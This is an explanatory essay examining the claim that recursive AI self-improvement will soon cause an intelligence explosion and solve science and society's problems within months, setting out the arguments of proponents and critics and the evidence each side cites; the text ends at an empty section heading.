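# Will AI that improves itself make humans irrelevant and solve science and society's problems within months?

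## What is being claimed, and the steps it depends on

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. Mathematicians and philosophers argued about the idea for decades before any machine could do this. It became a practical matter in 2025 and 2026, when companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, handed much of their programming to their own models.

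The strong form of the claim about this loop is that AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so it will soon design its own successors. Each successor would design the next one faster, and AI's abilities would far exceed the human level. Within months, AI would have solved the main problems of science and society and left people with nothing to contribute. Parts of this claim come from the people who run the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are already "in the singularity", an older term for this kind of runaway improvement. Riemer and Peter (2026) quote him and disagree in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he saw at least a 60% chance that a model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

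The strong claim is a chain of five steps:

1. AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies.
2. AI research therefore goes much faster.
3. The speed-up feeds itself, so that progress keeps accelerating.
4. The resulting AI solves the main problems of science and society within months.
5. People no longer matter to the work of the world.

Each step can be true without the next one being true. Step 1 is already roughly true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. But research needs more than code, and a company that gets its code sooner may wait longer for something else. Once Anthropic's engineers were producing more code, human review became the new bottleneck.

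Research can also become much faster without the speed-up feeding itself. If AI tools doubled a laboratory's pace once, progress would continue at twice the old rate but would not keep accelerating. For that, the better models would have to raise the pace again, by enough to make up for the remaining problems being harder. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above one, a small improvement grows from each development cycle to the next, and below one it dies away. In this model, progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. The steepness of a progress curve therefore neither establishes nor refutes step 3.

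The move from step 3 to step 4 is a move from being good at AI research to being good at everything else. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call these narrow and broad capabilities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, the loop needs only the narrow skill of finding better algorithms, which could improve rapidly while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. They think such uneven acceleration is plausible for work that is easy to check, including much of coding and mathematics. Testing whether a program runs faster is quick, whereas a school reform may take ten years to judge. Anthropic takes the loop very seriously but rejects the jump from step 3 to step 4. It argues that a fully self-improving AI would not by itself immediately change industry, society or markets, because nobody can know what a drug does over decades of use until those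 decades have passed.

Step 5 requires even more than step 4. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes three milestones from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can barely keep it going without any people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing all the humans, and "supremacy" when removing the humans would raise productivity. For humans to be irrelevant in the full sense, nearly every sector would have to reach supremacy. At parity, AI could already have solved a great many problems while people still had plenty to do.

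The claim needs every step to hold, so the chances of the steps multiply. Someone who gives each of steps 2 to 5 an 80% chance, provided the step before it holds, should give the whole chain about 41%. The 80% is only an illustration, and some steps are more doubtful than others. The world could still change a lot if a late step fails. Anthropic expects major changes even if models stopped improving today.

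### Good's argument of 1965

The classic argument for an explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had sketched it by 1959, according to Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better ones. He expected that ultraintelligent machines would design all later machines, that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything again.

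Good's argument is short because his definition already assumes much of what the argument needs. He starts from a machine that outperforms people at everything, including choosing what to build and judging whether it works. The present-day claim starts from machines that write code very well, which is a much narrower ability.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rebuilt the argument premise by premise and identified its most important assumption as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also showed that this might fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence allowed only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than the one before, as Good said, yet the series never gets more than about 21% above its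 starting point. An explosion therefore requires improvements that don't shrink from one generation to the next. Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good's "unquestionably" and add that the loop may run short of some other input. Good treated design as pure thought, but anyone who builds AI today also needs chips, data and the results of experiments.

Good's reasoning also includes no timescale, though he expected the first ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers bases his expectation of speed on a separate premise, that such machines would run on hardware much faster than the brain. Even so, he allowed decades for the step from slightly superhuman to vastly superhuman AI, though he said "within years" would not be unreasonable. Chalmers also noticed a gap that matters for step 4. Most of the abilities people care about do not amplify themselves, so they grow explosively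 only if they rise along with one that does. He thought scientific ability was more likely than happiness to rise in this way.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts during training, first until the model predicts text well and then until it does useful work. Building one takes roughly six stages, though in practice they overlap and teams go back and forth between them.

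| Stage | What happens | What it mainly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Researchers choose a change to the data, the design or the training method | People's judgement |
| Code | Engineers and AI agents write the programs that train the model across many chips | People, and chips to run the agents |
| Small experiments | Researchers try the idea on smaller models and check whether the gain survives at larger sizes | Chips, some waiting |
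| Large training run | The model learns from a huge body of data, then goes through further training on particular skills and behaviour | Chips, weeks or months of waiting |
| Testing | Staff and outside evaluators measure what the model can do and look for dangerous behaviour | People, chips, waiting |
| Release | The company decides to offer the model, serves it to users and watches for faults | People's decisions, chips |

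Final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute (chips and time on them) in 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, though these runs get most of the public attention. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product. So even an AI that produced ideas and code at no cost would still have to wait for compute to test them.

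The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that gains increasingly come from post-training, the further training after a model's main run, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that over 90% of the difficulty in doing post-training well lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model must not get worse at other things.

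AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little help, have changed the coding stage most, and they now run many of the experiments too. Anthropic describes this work as taking almost no human time, though it still uses compute. For now, it sees its own staff still supplying research taste, which means choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The loop's generation time is the time it takes to go through all the stages in the table once, from a model to the improved model it helped to build. Faster coding shortens only some of those stages.

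### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement that "we are not there yet", while *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI saw "early signs" of it in its current systems. The two companies may agree on the facts but define the term differently. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the definitions in use into three groups.

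The loosest definition of recursive self-improvement covers any way in which AI models help make better models. METR's researchers say Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Elon Musk use the term this way. Self-improvement in this sense is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next (*As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'*, Fortune, 2026).

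Anthropic uses the term more strictly, only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. In September 2026 it announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level request, under human supervision. That is feedback, but it falls short of full autonomy. Clark has used the term in both senses. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, where the AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, where the laboratories' productivity compounds.

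Under Lambert's definition, the loop must be closed, each round must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Full autonomy alone would not meet this definition, because a laboratory with no humans could still make slower and slower progress if the problems got harder faster than the models got better.

Recursive self-improvement here means AI systems helping to build better AI systems, which then help more, at any speed. This is the loosest meaning of the term, and the most useful here because it leaves the disputed questions open. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up from this feedback alone, with no growth in outside inputs such as chips or staff. An intelligence explosion is a period in which the feedback makes AI abilities grow faster and faster, far beyond the human level. Cunningham and colleagues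 use "intelligence explosion" only for abilities that go to infinity in finite time, but the strong claim doesn't require this.

Researchers also distinguish kinds of self-improvement by who decides what counts as better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies them by what the system improves (its behaviour in use, its training, its evaluator or the research process itself) and by how much humans still check the result. It mainly distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests for a program. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard or the process by which it improves, and nothing outside the system keeps these fixed. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind,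 mostly with an automatic measure of quality and people auditing the outcome.

Of the systems Chen and colleagues found, A-Evolve-Training came closest to a closed loop. It ran the whole post-training of a mid-sized model without human intervention, choosing data, launching runs and deciding what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87, and placed eighth out of roughly 4,000. At one point it detected that its own measure of progress no longer matched outside results and changed course. That is impressive, and it bears on whether AI can acquire judgement. But people had set the objective and the range of things to try, and four rounds still took several weeks.

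The survey covers only a sample of published work, classified by one person. It is weaker evidence about the companies than about the published field, because it includes work inside the leading laboratories only when they publish it. Bounded loops may also achieve a great deal. Chen and colleagues point out that none of the theoretical limits they reviewed caps what bounded improvement can achieve when people choose the direction.

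### Exponential and faster-than-exponential growth

The third step of the claim needs growth that is faster than exponential. A quantity grows exponentially when every doubling takes the same amount of time, and faster than exponentially when each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how many years a quantity starting at 1 takes to reach a given size under four growth patterns. In all four, the first doubling takes one year.

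| Size reached | Adds 1 every year | Doubles every year | Doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … of a year | Each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.75 |
| 16 | 15 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.88 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 10 | 2.93 | just under 2 |

In the last column, the waits of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to no more than two years, so in theory the quantity passes every finite size within that time. Chalmers quotes an early argument of this sort by Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a well-known writer on AI risk. In it, computing speed doubles after two years, then after one, then after six months, and so on at ever shorter intervals. As Chalmers says, physics rules out infinite growth, though it might allow growth to go very far before it stops.

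The column beside it looks much the same for the first few doublings. Its waits also shrink, but their total has no limit, so the quantity grows faster than any exponential yet stays finite on every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this middle class as important and neglected, and shows that the runaway in the last column cannot happen unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. For AI, that would mean completing each cycle of ideas, experiments, training and testing in weeks, then days, then hours.

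## The case for an intelligence explosion within months

People who expect an explosion think AI research suits such ever-shorter cycles better than almost any other work. Their case has five premises:

1. AI research takes place on computers, and researchers can check its results quickly.
2. AI already does most of the execution, meaning the coding, the running of experiments and the fixing of faults.
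3. Copies of an AI researcher are cheap, fast and tireless.
4. Most progress comes from incremental work of the kind AI does well.
5. Research taste may be one more skill that models acquire.

If all five hold, a company could hand the whole research process to its models and gain millions of researchers almost at once.

### Quick experiments and cheap copies

The best-known version of the case is *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner (2024). He calls it "strikingly plausible" that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do an AI researcher's job, will arrive by 2027. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that this job is done entirely on a computer, so AI could take it over without robots, whereas biology needs laboratories and trials on people. He adds that some of the past decade's biggest advances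 were simple, and that one amounted to fixing a bug. Researchers first trained the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on eight chips for a few days.

The best evidence for the second premise comes from inside the companies. Anthropic runs the same test on each new model, measuring how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 its model averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that speed-ups in real training runs are far smaller.

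It also asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents could measure how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which are the conditions under which AI executes best.

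Aschenbrenner's third premise is mostly arithmetic. A company that has trained one automated researcher can run copies of it on every chip it owns. He expected tens of millions of chips by 2027, enough for the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, when a leading laboratory then had a few hundred. The company could also run fewer copies faster. A million copies at about 100 times human speed would each do a year's work in under four days. The company wouldn't have to train each copy separately, and each could learn from what the others had tried. Actual numbers are still far smaller. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to International Business Times' *Claude Is Helping Build Its Own Successor* (2026).

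Better algorithms had been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, or about 100,000 over a decade. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could probably achieve that decade's gain in a year or less. He assumes that a million times the research effort would speed up progress only tenfold, because the automated researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and running only informative experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

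Aschenbrenner says that perhaps the most compelling counterargument came from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning contribute so little to progress at the leading laboratories. This is evidence against any forecast that rests on the number of researchers alone. For his forecast to hold, the AI copies must be much better than people at choosing and running experiments, as well as more numerous.

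### Routine work and research taste

Anthropic makes the most direct argument for the fourth premise. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does this work well. Anthropic concludes that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. People would set the direction, which is a small share of the work, and each would steer far more research than before.

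How much automation could speed up AI research depends on the share of the work that people still do. If they kept 5% of it and worked no faster than today, the whole process could speed up at most 20-fold, which is still enormous. This argument is weaker in measuring work by hours, because a few rare ideas may take little of the time but bring a large part of the gains. If so, automating the routine work would leave the most valuable step as slow as before.

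This makes the fifth premise important. Anthropic points out that models once failed at explaining jokes and working out what other people believe, but later learned to do both. Models might learn research taste too. To test this, the company found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the human's 51% of the time. For the best model of April 2026, the figure was 64%.

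These were moments when the human had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So in the spring of 2026 Claude was often useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but seldom improved on good judgement. Later models seem to be better. In August the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

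### Who expects an explosion, and when

Aschenbrenner thought the step from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than any human, might take less than a year. He allowed another couple of years for AI to master the last and hardest parts of a researcher's job. That put the tenfold speed-up in 2028 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He does not seem to have published a revised date. In May 2026, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

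The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, breaks this into milestones. AI first matches the best human programmer, then the best AI researcher, and then goes well beyond both. The supplement forecasts vast improvement over months to years, mainly from better software rather than more chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

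The forecasts have since moved a long way, first later and then earlier. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's old model had. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, and the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). In August the group put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's.

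The biggest revision came on November 10, 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather give up all its human researchers than its automated ones, even if the humans were the best team in the world. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task and be able to automate all white-collar work.

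Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, but it had to leave out most of its key evidence at Anthropic's request. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

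They arrived at 2027 using several methods, including staff estimates of how much AI raises their productivity, the share of research tasks AI performs, and a model of how research taste improves. Most of these gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because nearly all the methods rely on data about one company, Anthropic. If its staff overestimate their productivity gains, or if the company had an unusually good year, several of the estimates would be wrong together.

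Other forecasters drew similar conclusions that week. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation. If that trend continues, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and AI research could be close to fully automated by the end of that year.

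Todd had been more cautious in the spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he expected an intelligence explosion in three to four years if the trend continued, and in one to two if it accelerated. Anthropic's researchers reported being four times as productive, but Todd doubted this and preferred an estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs compute, he estimated that this gain would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold.

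By October, Todd (2026) thought that he and nearly everyone else had expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18. This is a good reason to take the early dates seriously, though being right about the trend so far does not show that it will speed up. Most forecasters also still expected much later dates. In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*.

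Anthropic's view is less extreme than the forecasts others build on its data. In June 2026 it described three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the work of developing AI and the gains compound, but people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and only compute and the search for better algorithms limit the pace. The company thought its evidence supported the second.

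It considered a stall unlikely because every ability it could measure, even those as hard to pin down as code quality, had kept rising along the same curve. It allowed that the curves might flatten, that more compute and data might not produce great judgement, or that chips and electricity might run short. A curve that has not flattened is only modest evidence against a stall, since growth that later levels off can look exponential for years. In *Import AI 455*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) did not expect full automation in 2026, but thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within a year or two, most likely at first with a model well behind the best.

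### Faster AI and solved problems

These forecasts are about AI's abilities, and none includes an end to disease, poverty or climate change within months. Aschenbrenner comes closest. He expects "dramatic leaps across other fields of science and technology within years", after explosive progress in AI research and then in robotics. Kokotajlo and colleagues predict an impact greater than that of the Industrial Revolution, but over a decade.

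The promises about medicine and poverty come from a different source, the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagines most diseases defeated and poverty greatly reduced. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement could bring many of the benefits the essay describes "quickly in some domains". The essay is among the most optimistic accounts by anyone running an AI company, yet it allows five to ten years for the medical advances after very powerful AI arrives.

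Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, yet says that a superintelligence that does what people want could solve some of the great challenges, "but not all of them". Some of these challenges would arrive before such an AI exists, and faster than human institutions were designed to handle.

Several of the forecasters who predict the earliest dates for an intelligence explosion expect disaster. Mowshowitz thinks an explosion this soon would probably kill everyone. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they want the whole industry to pause. The strong claim combines dates from forecasters like these with benefits predicted by optimists, who expect those benefits to take much longer.

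### What "months" would require

The months in these forecasts start when AI can do all of AI research. Aschenbrenner's "less than a year" begins with AGI, and the November forecasts begin with the superhuman researcher of 2027. Someone who says in December 2026 that AI will solve the world's problems within months is leaving out the time it takes to reach that starting point.

From that point, research would have to go much faster. Ten years' worth of progress would take five years at METR's estimate of twice the historical rate, and one year at Aschenbrenner's tenfold rate. Fitting it into six months would require a 20-fold rate. The number of chips would grow little in that time, so nearly all of the extra speed would have to come from using them better. AI would also have to choose the direction of research, because even a few per cent of the work left to people at today's speed would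 hold back a 20-fold acceleration.

The gains must also continue. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI reaches superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the explosion. Davidson and Daniel Eth have modelled that condition in more detail.

Each cycle of self-improvement must also become short, even though it includes training a new model. When the AI Futures Project added that training time to its forecasting model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also set a minimum of six months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for delays that the forecasting model leaves out.

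Companies and governments would have to let this happen. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A pause like the one the forecasters recommend would therefore make their dates wrong without refuting their reasoning.

Even then, the intelligence explosion would have sped up only AI research. Anthropic expects the skills of an automated AI researcher to transfer to the rest of science and let AI "begin to revolutionize other fields". Solving the world's main problems within months would require the research in those fields and everything that follows it, including trials, construction and political decisions, to fit into the same few months.

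## The case that progress will be fast but will not explode or transform the world in months

Many critics of the strong claim also expect AI to improve very quickly. Some doubt step 3 of the chain, because they think AI helps to build better AI but the feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating. Others doubt step 4. They accept that extremely capable AI may arrive soon, perhaps even through an explosion, but argue that everything that follows will move only as fast as laboratories, factories and governments can. The two doubts are independent, and the strong claim fails if either is right.

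### Feedback that is real but too weak

In September, the futurist Ramez Naam, who foresaw the boom in solar power and batteries, set out a detailed case against an explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated from current data that the feedback from AI improving itself would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, and he allows that AI might one day do all the research and coding itself. But he thinks automating the work would not remove its diminishing returns. If each gain in ability takes more work than the last, a fully automated laboratory has to do that extra work too.

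A vast increase in AI activity can bring a much smaller increase in research. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, yet ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. But the figures don't measure the quality of the experiments, and a shortage of chips may have limited their number however useful the agents were.

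Naam also doubts that huge numbers of copies would make up for this. He argues that adding agents gets many problems solved sooner but does much less to help AI solve harder ones, and may eventually stop helping with those at all. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's 100 million automated researchers would be far less useful than you would expect from their number. A possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. This single success doesn't show how far a handful of agents would have got, but it makes it harder to believe that swarms only speed up easy work.

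In September, Naam saw no signs of acceleration, but in November METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This weakens one of his supporting points, but his main argument can still hold because a one-off speed-up need not sustain itself. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, calls the process "lossy self-improvement" in Interconnects. He argues that models become central to building new models, but friction uses up much of the gain. He expects progress to look closer to a straight line than to an exponential in hindsight.

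Much of the friction arises because agents can optimise only narrow targets. They are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen, but a lower error doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. The best researchers watch many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. Lambert's earlier essay, *State of play of AI progress* (2025), describes a case from building a model called Tülu 3. His team found that a small set of examples about following instructions also made the model better at mathematics. He calls this a lucky find that an agent would not reach by pushing up one score.

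Adding agents also has diminishing returns. Lambert writes that a researcher who goes from one agent to three or four gains a lot, and some people can make use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same problem, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. Finally, people decide who gets the chips, and Lambert doubts that a company would give AI systems billions of dollars' worth of compute to use entirely on their own, though he considers this a minor obstacle compared with the others.

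Lambert's account draws on experience more than measurement, and part of it is out of date. In 2025 he supported it by asking, as many others did, why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had made no discoveries. Models have since solved famous open problems. He now places the limit higher, at inventing wholly new approaches to AI, such as models that keep learning after their release. This claim is hard to test because ideas that big come years apart anyway. The limit also matters less if Anthropic is right that routine improvements can compound without such ideas.

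### Who has to prove what

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. This would require growth to stay fast while intelligence multiplies many times over, and few things grow like that for long. In 1960 researchers fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Population growth has since slowed, and forecasters expect the population to flatten at around 11 billion.

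Thorstad therefore treats an explosion as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to slow as well. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and the rest take more work. For example, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. AI systems that replaced human researchers would be left with the same harder ideas. A single stage that is hard to speed up can also delay the whole process, and energy, materials and the laws of physics set further limits.

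His last reason is that ability grows much more slowly than the computing power used to achieve it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential growth in compute has brought only linear gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the result depends on how ability is measured. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

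Thorstad also examines the reasoning of Chalmers, a philosopher who takes an explosion seriously. Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who he said was only somewhat better than the average person at designing things, yet designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of a field, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it is poor evidence about the tenth or the hundredth generation of self-improving machines.

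The other is Nick Bostrom, who wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

*speed of improvement = research effort ÷ difficulty of improving further*

Suppose that AI supplies the effort, so that the effort grows in proportion to the AI's intelligence. What happens next depends on the difficulty.

| As intelligence doubles, the difficulty … | Intelligence then grows … |
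|---|---|
| halves | faster than exponentially, reaching infinity at a finite date |
| stays the same | exponentially |
| doubles | linearly, as in Lambert's forecast |

Bostrom's example of an explosion, in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, assumes that the difficulty halves. To justify this, he supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into improving them stayed roughly constant. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant. By 2014, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as much research as in 1971. On those figures the difficulty had been rising, which points towards the bottom of the table.

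Thorstad concludes that an intelligence explosion deserves little confidence until its defenders produce much stronger evidence, though he does not call it impossible. He concedes that diminishing returns may do little to hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. AI could outperform every human researcher without being thousands of times more intelligent, so his argument is much stronger against a godlike machine than against AI that quickly becomes somewhat better than the best humans. He also published in 2024, before AI companies had much data on AI doing research, and newer evidence could meet the burden of proof he sets.

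### The "self" in self-improvement

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) says he finds the term "recursive self-improvement" misleading and asks what the "self" is supposed to be. A model improves only if it has a source of feedback that shows which of its attempts were better. In coding and mathematics, a program can check the answer, and training then reinforces whatever led to a correct one. Salvaggio thinks this explains why models have improved so much at these tasks. He sees no comparable feedback for deciding which question to study or when to abandon an approach. He expects copies of one model to converge on the same habits if they get no new input from outside.

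He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed badly at the research, carrying on with approaches that were plainly not working instead of starting again. This is good evidence of what agents could do unaided in mid-2026, though it is of little use for judging the models of 2027. A-Evolve-Training, the automated system in Chen and colleagues' survey, did change course, but it relied on outside results to do so, the kind of signal Salvaggio has in mind.

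His objection counts against the idea that AI will improve itself in a closed loop without people. It is compatible with recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, since AI can help to build better AI while people supply the judgement.

### How believers answer

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI and expects superintelligence by 2030, replied to objections like these in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He argues that AI research has plenty of automatic signals, such as a model's error on text kept out of its training, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Gains on such measures also spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple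 coding problems, and those models are now useful in many fields.

Another objection, which Lambert shares, is that progress depends on good data and that AI will struggle to produce it. Patel agrees that progress depends on good data. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in models' initial training than better designs did. But most of the improvement came from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do this work routinely, so Patel thinks an AI that can do their job could do it too.

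Patel also bases his optimism on AI's record in other fields. In a passage quoted in Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he points out that AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years wherever it could practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers. He expects the same to happen in AI research, and one year then to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6. This is a serious reply to Salvaggio, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a good measure lets a researcher recognise a better model after training it, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment fell short earlier, in choosing what to try and what would count as evidence.

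In a comment under Lambert's 2025 essay, a reader who thinks an explosion is likely gave a different reply, arguing that *AI 2027* had already allowed for messy research. Its forecast assumes that fully automated coding would speed up AI research only fivefold, and that people working without AI would need about five more years to get from there to an AI that can do all of AI research. The 25-fold speed-up comes only once AI is better than people at the messy parts too. On this reading, Lambert has given reasons to expect an explosion later, but no reason it would fail to happen once AI can do all of the research.

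None of these replies answers Naam's argument, because an AI could be the best researcher in the world and still find each gain harder to achieve than the one before. The better reply is that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges, and so does Aschenbrenner's forecast. The two sides disagree about how steeply returns diminish, which has to be measured, and few measurements exist so far.

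### A world that sets its own pace

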